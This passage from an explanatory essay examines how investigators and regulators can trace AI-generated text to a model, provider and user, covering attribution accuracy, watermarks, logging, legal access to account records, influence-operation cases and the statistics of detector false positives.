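| Student built on Qwen3-8B | Gemini | Gemini | 63.3% | 1.5% |
| Grok-4.7 | None | GPT | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | GPT | 90.6% | 0.1% |
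| Kimi-K2.6 | None | Claude | 85.2% | 0.1% |
| Granite-3.0-8B | None | Gemini | 43.7% | 74.6% |

ATLAS identified the teacher's family for all six students, attributing more of each student's texts to that family than to any other. It was less reliable on single texts, and attributed more than a third of the texts from the Gemini student in the table to GPT or Claude.

ATLAS attributed 92.9% of one student model's texts to Claude, although Claude wrote none of them. Ko and colleagues present this as a success, and it is one for discovering whose output a model was trained on, but it is an error for finding the company responsible for a text. A student's texts can even be easier to match to a model family than the family's own texts. ATLAS assigned 76.0% of the texts from another student, trained on Gemini, to Gemini, but the five-family version recognised at most 67.5% of texts from newer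 Gemini models. The two set-ups differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

Distillation may not be the whole explanation. Texts from Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi also matched another company's model family, but Ko and colleagues do not assume that the developers of these three models distilled it. The option to reject a text rarely helped. Although it worked for most texts from Granite, a small model, it worked for fewer than 1 in 200 texts from Grok, DeepSeek or Kimi.

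Suppose the website's owner had downloaded the Claude student built on Qwen and used it to write the vaccine article. ATLAS would probably attribute the article to Claude, and Anthropic's detector would probably find no watermark. Together, these results would look like evidence that Anthropic had failed to mark its output, even though the website's owner probably had the duty to mark the article.

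Checking more articles from the same site would make the investigator more confident in the wrong answer. If the owner had used Grok-4.7 for 100 articles, ATLAS would attribute about 92 of them to GPT. Pooling articles helps when errors are random, because they partly cancel out, but these errors are systematic because the student model resembles its teacher.

Adding Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi to the candidate list would presumably help, since anyone can collect their output, but outsiders can't collect output from a private model that a company trained for its own use.

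### Mixed, rewritten, short and non-English texts

Many real articles combine human and model writing. One OpenTuringBench task uses human-written text that a model has revised and continued. ATLAS identified the right model in 41.92% of these cases, compared with 99.80% on ordinary texts from the same benchmark. On the mixed texts, it did better than the best earlier method (32.36%) and random guessing among the seven models (14%), but most of its answers were still wrong.

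Less is known about attribution when one model rewrites another's text. OpenTuringBench includes rewriting, but each model rewrites its own earlier output, so ATLAS's score of 98.79% on that benchmark doesn't show which model it would name if two were involved. The benchmark on which kNNProxy scored 84% includes paraphrased texts, but Wong and colleagues don't report attribution results for them separately. The second model probably leaves the stronger trace because it chose the final words. Naming that model could still help, since its provider may also have been required to mark the text, but it wouldn't identify the provider whose system invented the recall.

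Attribution would probably also name the model that translated a text, although a translation needs no mark.

Short texts contain less evidence. To illustrate Radvand and colleagues' result, if the error rate followed an exponential curve exactly, a hypothetical rate of 1% at 400 tokens would become 10% at 200 tokens and 32% at 100. MAABench has no texts much shorter than 90 words, so its figures don't measure performance on a two-sentence post. The vaccine article, at 300 words, is longer than the benchmark's texts, which should help. TRACE would not work for it, because Shetty and colleagues describe adapting their method to texts under 10,000 tokens as an open problem.

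The evidence also comes mostly from English text. Shetty and colleagues used only English books, and MAABench takes its starting material from English-language collections. Ko and colleagues mention a multilingual benchmark from 2026 but report no ATLAS results on it. Article 50 applies equally to text in Estonian or Maltese, so a laboratory would need to measure error rates in those languages before an authority relied on its result.

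All of this can happen without anyone trying to hide the source. A publisher who knew about attribution could also ask a chatbot to write like a rival one, and Shetty and colleagues did not test paraphrasing or imitation of another style.

### Families, versions, providers and products

ATLAS identifies only a model's family, so even a correct answer does not directly identify the version, provider or product.

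Identifying a model's version is harder than identifying its family because successive models from one developer write alike. Shetty and colleagues found that classifiers tended to confuse models of the same family, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Several classifiers scored higher when any model from the right family counted as correct. The version can matter legally because a provider might have added a watermark to one model before another, and one would need to know the version to tell whether to expect a watermark in the text.

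A model's family name is less useful for finding the provider when anyone can download and run the model, as they can with Llama. The name "GPT" narrows the search more, although other firms also build products on GPT.

Attribution can probably identify the model underlying a product. In the new-domain test, Ko and colleagues also replaced the standard instructions with a persona, such as a patent specialist, and ATLAS still identified the right model family in 97.97% of cases. A small firm's own instructions to Claude would therefore be unlikely to disguise it. But telling two such products apart would require samples from each, and their text might not differ enough.

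### The Code's judgement

The Code treats detection without marks, which it calls forensic detection, as optional. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Code describes these methods as not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. Another law firm, PLMJ, adds that only specialists will have access to forensic detection tools.

In the Code, forensic detection means recognising AI content that has lost its marks, which is easier than naming the model behind it. MAABench's high detection scores are weak evidence against the Code's judgement because the benchmark uses uniform requests and has no mixed authorship. The judgement fits the evidence on attribution well. ATLAS is wrong about a quarter of the time when both the domain and the model version are new, and it almost never flags text from Grok or Kimi as coming from a family outside its list.

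A provider that signs the Code therefore can't leave out the watermark and rely on investigators to recognise its model's style. The Code's rules for providers do not stop an authority from using attribution as a lead, for instance to decide which company to question first about the vaccine article. If that company was not involved, the authority has lost some time and can question the next one.

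## Tracing a text to the person who had it generated

Suppose the investigator has correctly identified the model behind the vaccine article. Millions of people may use that model, and any of them could have asked it for a recall notice. To find the one who did, the investigator has to trace the model to its provider, then to an account, and then to the person or company behind that account.

### What can break the trail

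Identifying the right provider from the model is hard when a small firm's writing tool runs on a larger company's model. The tool usually sends requests to the model through a programming interface, so the larger company's records contain only the small firm's account. Only the small firm knows which customer requested the text. The chain can also include a company that modifies someone else's generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. According to the European Commission, that company becomes the provider of a new system.

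An investigator who has identified the provider still needs a record linking the text to a user's account. The provider may never have stored the text, or may have deleted it. Its records may also cover only part of the person's AI use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work, as the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh claimed to have done.

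An account may carry a false name. In *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), INPACT, a group that investigates Russian influence operations, describes two invoices made out to a Western name. They were from April and May 2026, for basic subscriptions costing a little over €20 a month each. INPACT concluded that the real user was Artur Tevosyan, a key figure in the Central African Republic for Politology. This network grew out of the Wagner Group, and Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, now controls it. If OpenAI or Anthropic had searched its records for Tevosyan's name, it might have found nothing.

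A person can run a downloaded model privately without an account. Any record of the request is then on that person's own computer, so an investigator can't use it without already knowing whose computer to search.

The vaccine case is easier in one respect, because the company is the deployer. An authority that traces the account to the company doesn't need to find out who typed the request.

### Matching a text against stored outputs

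A provider that stores its system's answers can search them for a disputed text. This is called logging, or retrieval. If the text is an exact copy, an ordinary text search will find it. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*, showed how to find an edited copy as well:

1. The provider stores each answer and converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
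2. It converts the disputed text in the same way.
3. It finds the stored answer whose numbers are closest.
4. It reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

Krishna and colleagues tested this search on a store of 15 million answers. It found between 80% and 97% of texts that another model had paraphrased, and wrongly matched 1% of human-written texts. Paraphrasing harms the search less than it harms a watermark, because most of the meaning remains. Sadasivan and colleagues replied in the same year that paraphrasing a text several times weakens the search considerably.

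The bigger the store, the more likely it is to contain an unrelated answer that looks like a match. If p is the chance that one unrelated answer passes the threshold, and the store holds N independent answers, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that a text falsely matches any one stored answer, is one in a billion, a search of 15 million answers gives a false match 1.5% of the time, and a search of a billion answers does so 63% of the time. Real stores could be far larger. OpenAI told Axios in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, it would write 15 million answers in under nine minutes. A provider can raise the threshold for a match, but then it misses more paraphrases. Searching only answers from the days before publication helps more.

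The date also matters because readers may paste the published article into the same chatbot and ask for a translation or a tidier version, and the store would then contain close copies that belong to innocent accounts. Two users who made similar requests could also have received similar answers. It doesn't matter which of the two answers the search finds if the aim is only to learn whether the chatbot wrote the text, but a search for the person who requested it could then identify the wrong user.

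Only the provider can run such a search, so an investigator still has to work out which provider to ask.

### Watermarks that carry a user number

A provider could put a user or session number into the watermark. The detector would recover the number from the text, and the provider would use it to look up the account. The simplest design gives every user a different secret key and tests the text against all of them. But each additional key adds another chance of a false match, so the threshold for declaring a match has to rise with the number of users.

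The green-list example from earlier shows how much text this requires. Suppose 60% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green under the right key, against 50% by chance, and the provider wants no more than a 1% chance that any wrong key matches. The table gives the length at which an average unedited text just reaches the threshold.

| Users to tell apart | Bits needed | Threshold for z | Tokens needed |
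|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.3 | 455 |
| 1 million | 20 | 5.6 | 790 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 6.7 | 1,120 |

A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so each extra bit doubles the number of users a watermark can tell apart. Here, each extra bit requires about 33 more tokens. The vaccine article, with 400 tokens and a z of 4.0, could single out one user among about 300. Among a million users, about 30 wrong keys would score at least as high by chance. After the editing that cut z to 2.0, more than 20 of every thousand wrong keys would score at least that high by chance.

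Better designs need fewer tokens. Qu and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method could write a 20-bit number into 200 tokens, or 10 tokens per bit, and recover it from unedited text without error 97.6% of the time. Twenty bits are enough to give about a million users their own number, and 200 tokens is half the length of the vaccine article. However, a stronger watermark interferes more with the model's choice of words.

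For texts of a few hundred words, the rules are therefore a bigger obstacle than the technology.

### What the Code permits providers to record

Bontcheva and colleagues make logging optional in the Code and suggest that it may suit text better than other media. Logging alone does not satisfy the marking duty. A signatory that does log may store only output data, and must respect the protection of journalists' sources and delete the logs as soon as they have served their purpose. This part of the Code contains no general commitment to keep prompts or records of how people use the system.

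Read literally, the Code limits the log to output data, so the log would contain the vaccine article but not the name of the account that requested it. A match would prove that the chatbot wrote the text but would not identify the person who requested it. The provider might still find the account in saved conversations that it keeps for other reasons, but the Code doesn't require it to keep them.

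Signatories must also let users control what is logged, how it is stored and for how long. This is a reasonable privacy rule, but a publisher planning a false recall notice has good reason to choose the shortest period. China's log rule at least prevents users who ask for text without a visible label from opting out of logging entirely.

The European Commission's advice against processing information about a text's creator concerns marking and detection, so a provider can still hold names and payment details for billing or security if data protection law allows it. Another reason not to put user numbers in watermarks is that the Code requires signatories to include in the detection result any additional information a watermark carries. Read literally, this rule would show a user's number to every journalist, researcher or police officer with access to the detector, unless data protection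 law prevented it.

The Code also protects people who run checks by barring detection services from keeping a copy of the text afterward. A newspaper can therefore test a leaked document without leaving a copy on the provider's servers, although the provider may keep limited traffic logs for security.

### How authorities and litigants can obtain account records

The EU's most direct route is for criminal cases. Since 18 August 2026, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543 has let a judge or prosecutor in one member state order a service provider that operates in the EU to hand over data, even if the provider is based elsewhere. An order for a user's identity can concern any crime, but an order for the content of conversations needs a judge's approval and, with some exceptions, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The provider normally has 10 days to respond, or eight hours in an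 emergency.

This regulation may not help with the vaccine article. A missing label normally leads to an administrative fine rather than a prosecution, so an authority would need to suspect a crime such as fraud to use it. The regulation also may not cover every chatbot. One test is whether storing data for users is a defining part of the service, which is easier to argue for a chatbot that saves conversations than for one that discards them.

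A market surveillance authority can more simply start with the website's owner. The EU's market surveillance regulation, which also applies to AI systems, lets it require businesses to provide information that shows who owns a website. For the vaccine article, that information identifies the deployer without any request for chat records. Account records would be more useful if the owner claimed that a person had written the article. A record showing that the company's account had received the same 300 words an hour before publication would be strong evidence against that claim, but it would not show whether an editor had then reviewed the text.

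Private litigants in the EU depend mostly on national law. In *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), a case about a damaged trolleybus, the Court of Justice held that EU data protection law did not oblige the police to tell a victim the identity of the person it wanted to sue, but allowed them to do so if national law provided for it.

In the United States, someone harmed by an anonymous text can sue an unnamed defendant and then seek a subpoena, an order to produce evidence, for the account holder's identity. Many courts first test the claim. *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court decision, requires the claimant to try to notify the anonymous writer, identify the exact statements and produce enough evidence to support the case. The court then weighs the strength of the claim against the right to speak anonymously.

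US criminal investigators have already tried to trace text to a user's account. In October 2025, Forbes reported that they had used a warrant to seek information from OpenAI about the person who entered particular prompts, and called it the first known warrant of this kind. A suspect in a child abuse investigation had described the prompts to an undercover agent. Investigators identified him without OpenAI's data, from personal details he had mentioned in his conversations with the agent.

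A court can also order a provider to keep or hand over logs in a case that has nothing to do with the users, even if the provider has promised to delete them. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

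### How OpenAI found two influence operations

One case shows which evidence worked when a provider had full access to its own records. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts. One group, in Russia, ran a fake research centre and spread false stories in Latin America. The other, in Iran, invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names.

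Account records pointed to Russia and Iran. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators wrote their prompts mainly in Russian or Persian. They used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, but OpenAI still judged that the accounts came from those two countries.

The operators' own prompts provided much of the rest. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that the Russian group mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to its superiors. In one, the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI could then look for matching news stories. A Peruvian outlet had reported such an event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament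 had reacted to coverage of it. A private report that no outsider would have seen connected the accounts with this campaign.

The same reports contained clues about which organisation might be responsible. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators took credit for work others had already linked to Politology, including an invented story that Argentina's President Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology. OpenAI could not confirm that Politology was responsible, and its caution seems right, because the operators sometimes claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with and someone outside Politology could have asked the same questions.

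The published texts would have been a poor starting point. Much of the fake centre's output was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, so a test for AI writing would have missed it. The Iranian operators did use ChatGPT to polish their articles, and model attribution might have identified GPT as the source, but that would have pointed to OpenAI rather than Iran.

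In an earlier case, a published text contained a useful clue unrelated to any model's style. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed Israeli think tank whose website called a German government "the Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light", the German nickname for that coalition, so a Slavic speaker had probably drafted the article and translated it by machine. OpenAI's models had not written it. The operators had asked ChatGPT to remove such clues from their social media posts, but OpenAI could see that request.

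OpenAI did not publicly name a person in either October case. It thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of a firm for hire but could not identify the firm. INPACT's investigation did name a person, but it relied on invoices that INPACT had obtained itself. Lautman notes that the investigation did not establish whether Tevosyan's accounts belonged to the Russian group that OpenAI banned.

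Records from other companies can help trace a text further. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) recounts that, in 2024, OpenAI shared information about an Iranian operation and Meta then confirmed an Iranian connection behind an Instagram account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI shared information on both October cases with the authorities. A ban alone has little effect on the people behind an account. OpenAI (2025) had to ban accounts linked to STORM-2035 again the year after it first disrupted the operation.

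### The arguments for tracing and for anonymity

A false vaccine recall can lead people to refuse a vaccine they need, and its author can't be held accountable if nobody can identify them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar argument in *K.U. v. Finland* (2008). An unknown person had placed a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet company identify that person. The court held that internet users' confidentiality could not be absolute and that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life.

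But the records that would expose a hoaxer would also expose a whistleblower who had a chatbot polish an anonymous complaint. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who tried to use Claude for surveillance systems that identify and monitor dissidents, so the risk is real. User numbers in watermarks would also burden some writers more than others, because fluent writers could stay anonymous by avoiding the chatbot, while people who needed help with the language would leave their number in every text.

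Courts have also protected anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Austrian courts had violated a newspaper's freedom of expression by ordering it to identify online commenters without properly weighing the interests involved. The European court held that the commenters' anonymity mattered, even though it did not treat them as journalistic sources, which have stronger protection.

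Tracing may miss the people who do the most harm. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) describes leaked memos from March and May 2026 in which Politology ordered its staff to remove identifying details from anything they submitted to AI models and to delete temporary sessions straight after use. Politology also decided to run models on its own hardware. A provider would find little about an organisation that followed those rules, but would still have complete records of ordinary users.

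But people do not always follow such rules. The invoices that INPACT linked to Tevosyan date from after the first memo. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other operators who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed their security precautions. Such carelessness makes existing account records useful even against professionals, and providers can act on it without numbering every user's texts.

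Disclosing account records by court order is therefore easier to justify than putting user numbers in watermarks. A judge can examine the vaccine article, consider what harm it did and refuse the request before anyone learns a name. A watermark would put a user number in every text as the chatbot wrote it, including the many that nobody has good reason to trace.

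## Weighing a match as evidence

Somebody has to decide how far to trust a match before a judge releases an account record or an authority questions a company because of it. Even if a detector has a false positive rate of only 1%, about half of the matches it reports can be wrong, because the share of correct matches also depends on what proportion of the checked texts come from the source in question.

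### From a hit to a probability

Suppose fact-checkers run 10,000 texts through provider X's watermark detector, and X's system wrote 100 of them. The detector flags 90% of X's texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Texts from X | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports a watermark | 90 | 99 |
| The detector reports none | 10 | 9,801 |

Only 90 of the 189 hits, or 48%, are right. False hits outnumber true ones because 1% of 9,900 texts is more than 90% of 100. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the detector would produce about one false hit, and 99% of its hits would be right.

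The same calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result if the text comes from X, divided by its chance if it doesn't. Here it is 90% / 1% = 90. The odds before the test were 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 90 gives odds of 90 to 99 after a hit, which is again a probability of 48%.

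A laboratory can measure the likelihood ratio, but the odds before the test depend on what else the investigator knows. An authority that had found that the owner of the news-like website paid for X's chatbot might put the chance that X's system wrote the vaccine article at 50% before the test. The same match would raise that chance to 99%.

### The same calculation for model attribution

When both the domain and the model version were new, ATLAS chose among five model families and was right 74.27% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly, it would assign 6.43% of a family's texts to each of the four wrong families. The likelihood ratio for a match would then be 74.27 / 6.43, or about 11.5. If a family had a 5% chance of being the source beforehand, a match would raise that chance to about 38%.

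| Result | Likelihood ratio | From 1% | From 5% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS names the family | 11.5 | 10% | 38% | 92% |
| Watermark hit, 1% false positives | 90 | 48% | 83% | 99% |
| Watermark hit, 0.01% false positives | 9,000 | 99% | 99.8% | 99.99% |

However, the errors were skewed towards Claude. ATLAS attributed about 92% of Claude's texts to Claude, but also 52.5% of Gemini's and 24.2% of GPT's. An answer of "Claude" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8 against Gemini and 3.8 against GPT. If the three families were equally likely beforehand and no others were possible, that answer would raise the probability that Claude wrote the text from 33% to about 55%.

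A match can be almost worthless as evidence if a model outside the list could have written the text. Ko and colleagues found that the three-family version of ATLAS attributed 93.8% of texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, a Chinese model, to Claude. Even if that version recognised every text by Claude, the likelihood ratio between the two models would be at most 1.07, so a match to Claude would barely help an investigator who considers both possible to decide which one wrote the text.

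Investigators can multiply likelihood ratios from different tests, but only if the tests' errors are independent. A watermark hit and an attribution result are fairly independent, because one relies on a secret key and the other on style. Together, ratios of 90 and 11.5 would raise a 1% chance to 91%. Two detectors that both judge style are less independent, since a human-written essay that misleads one may well mislead the other.

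### Measured false positive rates

Most independent tests cover commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram, which look for AI-like style and need no watermark. These detectors estimate whether AI wrote a text but do not identify the company whose model wrote it.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran both tools on essays from applicants to a US master's programme. The essays were 250 to 500 words long, a range that includes the length of the vaccine article. Three years of the essays were written before ChatGPT was in use, so any AI verdict on them was almost certainly wrong. GPTZero labelled 0.1% to 0.3% of these earlier essays as AI-written with high confidence, and Pangram at most 0.1%.

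These rates count only verdicts of "AI". Both tools can also call a text "mixed", and counting "mixed" as "AI" raised the rates to 0.6–1.0% for GPTZero and 1.4–2.8% for Pangram. Anyone relying on a detector's published error rate should check which verdicts it covers.

Vendors' own figures can be much lower. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays. Isley and colleagues found a rate of 0.1% in two of the three years, which is more than ten times as high, though they tested different essays.

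A small test cannot confirm such a low rate. If a detector produces no false positives on n human texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5%. Supporting a rate of 0.01% would require about 30,000 human texts with no false positives. Epoch AI used a larger sample, 495 passages by 99 authors. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram and GPTZero again produced no false positives, while a third tool, Originality.ai, flagged 19 passages, or 3.8%.

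Free tools can be far worse. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged 0.0% of them as AI-written, and Log-rank flagged 100%. When a professional editor corrected the texts by hand, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% and another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports error rates as high as 78% for open-source tools on human text.

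Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that institutions first decide how many false accusations they can tolerate and then look for a tool that stays under that cap. This order is sensible because an institution that buys the tool first tends to use the vendor's threshold. In their tests, only Pangram stayed under a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy.

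News articles may be harder to classify than essays. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares the two leading tools on 1,000 newspaper articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, GPTZero labelled 108 as human-written. Nobody knows which tool was right about those 108, but at least one tool makes many more mistakes on news than the tests on essays suggest.

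### Many detectors, many texts

An investigator who doesn't know which provider to suspect may try every available watermark detector. Each detector adds false matches at a steady rate, but it adds true matches only if that provider's system wrote some of the texts.

Suppose the fact-checkers run nine more companies' detectors on the same 10,000 texts, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and none of those companies' systems wrote any of the texts. The nine detectors add about 900 false hits and no true ones, so the share of hits that are correct falls from 48% to 8%. If each of the nine companies' systems had written 100 of the texts, the share would have stayed at 48%. It therefore makes sense to start with the most widely used models and to try an obscure product's detector only if something points to that product.

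Investigators can also require stronger evidence from each detector. To keep the chance of a false hit on one text at about 1% across ten detectors, each needs a false positive rate of about 0.1%. For the green-list watermark, this raises the required z-score from 2.3 to 3.1. The unedited vaccine article scored 4.0 and would still exceed that threshold, but a stricter threshold misses more texts that people have edited.

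Testing many texts by one author or publisher has a similar effect. Each applicant in Isley and colleagues' study submitted five essays, and GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants, roughly five times its rate per essay. Even if a detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human-written articles, a website that published 300 of them a day would have a 26% chance of at least one false match each day. One flagged article on such a site is therefore weak evidence, whereas 200 out of 300 would be hard to explain by chance.

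### Writers whom detectors misjudge

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher one for some writers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) restates their finding that the detectors misclassified more than half of these essays but were almost perfect on essays by US eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

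Liang and colleagues traced the problem to predictable word choice, which language models share with writers who have a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though an AI had now rewritten part of each one. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

Later results are more reassuring, at least for the best tools. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants to a competitive master's programme or for applicants who had to take an English test, but both groups probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, said after the 2023 study that it found a significant gap only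 in texts under 300 words. The vaccine article is right at that limit, and many social media posts are shorter.

The effect also varies by language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) finds that essays by non-native speakers of Czech are less predictable on average than those by native speakers, the opposite of the English result. An EU authority therefore can't assume that an error rate or bias measured in English applies to other languages.

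For autistic writers, the evidence that detectors mistake their style for AI is still anecdotal.

These differences change how strongly a match counts as evidence. A detector that finds 90% of AI texts with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a likelihood ratio of 900. If the false positive rate for writers like the accused is actually 5%, the ratio is only 18. A court should ask for the false positive rate among similar writers and texts. If nobody has measured it, the average rate may be badly misleading.

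### Rulings on detector evidence

Universities have more experience with disputes over AI detection than regulators do. Their cases concern cheating, but they raise the same question of whether a score is enough evidence to punish somebody.

In January 2026, a New York court annulled Adelphi University's finding that a first-year student, Orion Newby, had used AI to write an essay. Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%, but two other detectors that Newby's parents used put the chance of AI writing at 0%. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge (Marber, 2026) objected that the university had ignored the two contrary results, had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, and had let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. An email from the accusing professor also weakened the accusation. The court did not assess Turnitin's accuracy, so the ruling is more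 relevant to fair procedure than to detectors.

Students do not always win when they challenge these decisions in court. In February, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) described the case of a University of Minnesota student whose exam answers faculty thought showed signs of AI use. The court found substantial evidence for the university's decision. But human judgement may not be stronger evidence than software. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI-written. When the officers leaned towards AI, their judgement matched GPTZero's label 67.8% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 2. A professor who knows a student's earlier work, or can question the student about an answer, may do better.

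By June 2026, GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) listed one win for a student, two for schools and three pending cases in the United States. No court on the list had ruled that a detector was itself unlawful. In the UK, the student ombudsman has upheld complaints against universities that relied on Turnitin, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. One of these universities had not properly considered a student's essay plans and other preparation.

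Washington State University gave up Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, vice provost Davis (2026) calculated that a 1% error rate on the 148,547 assignments checked in one term would mean about 1,485 false flags. That is slightly too high, because some of those assignments were presumably AI-written and could not be false positives. The university's hearing record is more telling. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of its hearings on AI use cleared the student because the accuser had no evidence besides a detector.

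A Chinese case is closest to the problem of an unlabelled article. A platform hid a 200-word post and banned its author, Tang, for a day because its detector had classified the post as unlabelled AI text. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* explains how the Beijing Internet Court divided the burden of proof. A user should normally offer some evidence of human authorship, such as a draft, but Tang had written the post on the spot and had none. The platform had to explain the detector's result because it both controlled the detector and ruled on the post. It could not do so, and the court ordered it to restore the post.

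The Beijing court's approach seems right for disclosure rules too. People rarely keep proof that they wrote a short text themselves, while anyone who relies on a detector can be expected to know its error rate.

### Why a negative result proves little

A negative result also has a likelihood ratio. If a detector finds 90% of provider X's texts and wrongly flags 1% of others, that ratio is 10% / 99%, or about 0.1. A negative result would then lower a 50% chance that X's system wrote the article to 9%. This is useful evidence only if the 90% detection rate applies to the text in question.

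A negative result is often weak evidence that AI did not write a text. After editors changed a quarter of the words, OpenAI's detector found only 17% of its watermarks. At that rate, a negative result would lower a 50% probability that AI wrote the text to just 46%. If the writing tool never added a watermark, the result would not change the probability at all. Detectors that look for AI style can also miss AI text. In Epoch AI's test, they missed at most 0.7% of ordinary AI texts, but they caught far fewer when the models imitated a particular author.

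This makes it harder for an authority to show that a provider failed to mark its output. The missing watermark is the violation, but it is also evidence that another system or a person wrote the text. Suppose attribution has raised the chance that X's model wrote the vaccine article to 38%. If X normally marks its texts and its detector finds 90% of them, a negative result reduces that chance to about 6%. The authority would need evidence of origin that depends on neither style nor the watermark, such as a stored output or the website owner's chat history. It could also test X's system without relying on the disputed article, by generating new texts with X's product and checking whether they carry a watermark.

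### What a signed result adds

Under the EU's Code, a detection result must carry a digital signature if someone requests one. The signature makes it hard to alter the result or pass it off as the result for another text, but it does not prove that the submitted text ever appeared on a particular web page. A fact-checker should therefore also save a dated copy of the page.

The signature does not make the result more likely to be right, since a false positive can also have a valid signature. The signed file can omit the score, the threshold or the error rate for texts of that length. It also doesn't show how many other detectors or articles the fact-checker tried first.

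Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to give market surveillance authorities their compliance documentation and access to their marking and detection tools on a reasoned request. An authority can therefore repeat the test and ask about errors. An accused website owner may be unable to do this, because providers can restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts. An authority that wants to rely on a match should give the owner the score and error rates and let an independent expert rerun the test.

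### How much certainty each use needs

The probability somebody needs before acting depends on the harm that a mistake would do:

minimum probability = harm of acting wrongly / (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly doing nothing)

The minimum probability is 90% if acting wrongly is nine times as harmful as wrongly doing nothing, and 10% if it is one ninth as harmful. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but the formula explains why the same match can justify a phone call and not a fine, since a mistaken fine does more harm.

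| Use | Harm if the match is wrong | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A lead for an investigator | Some wasted time | An attribution result or a single watermark hit |
| A platform label | Readers distrust an honest writer | A detector with a very low error rate on similar texts, cautious wording and a way to appeal |
| An administrative fine | A company loses money and reputation | A hit, separate evidence such as account records, and a chance for the company to reply |
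| A criminal conviction | A person may go to prison | Records and testimony that prove the case without the detector, with a hit as support |

ATLAS's 38% is enough to justify further investigation. Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI* sets the standard for finding cheating at "more likely than not", which neither 38% nor the 48% from the first watermark example meets. A platform needs much better odds because it checks so many texts. Even a false positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly label 100 of every million human-written posts.

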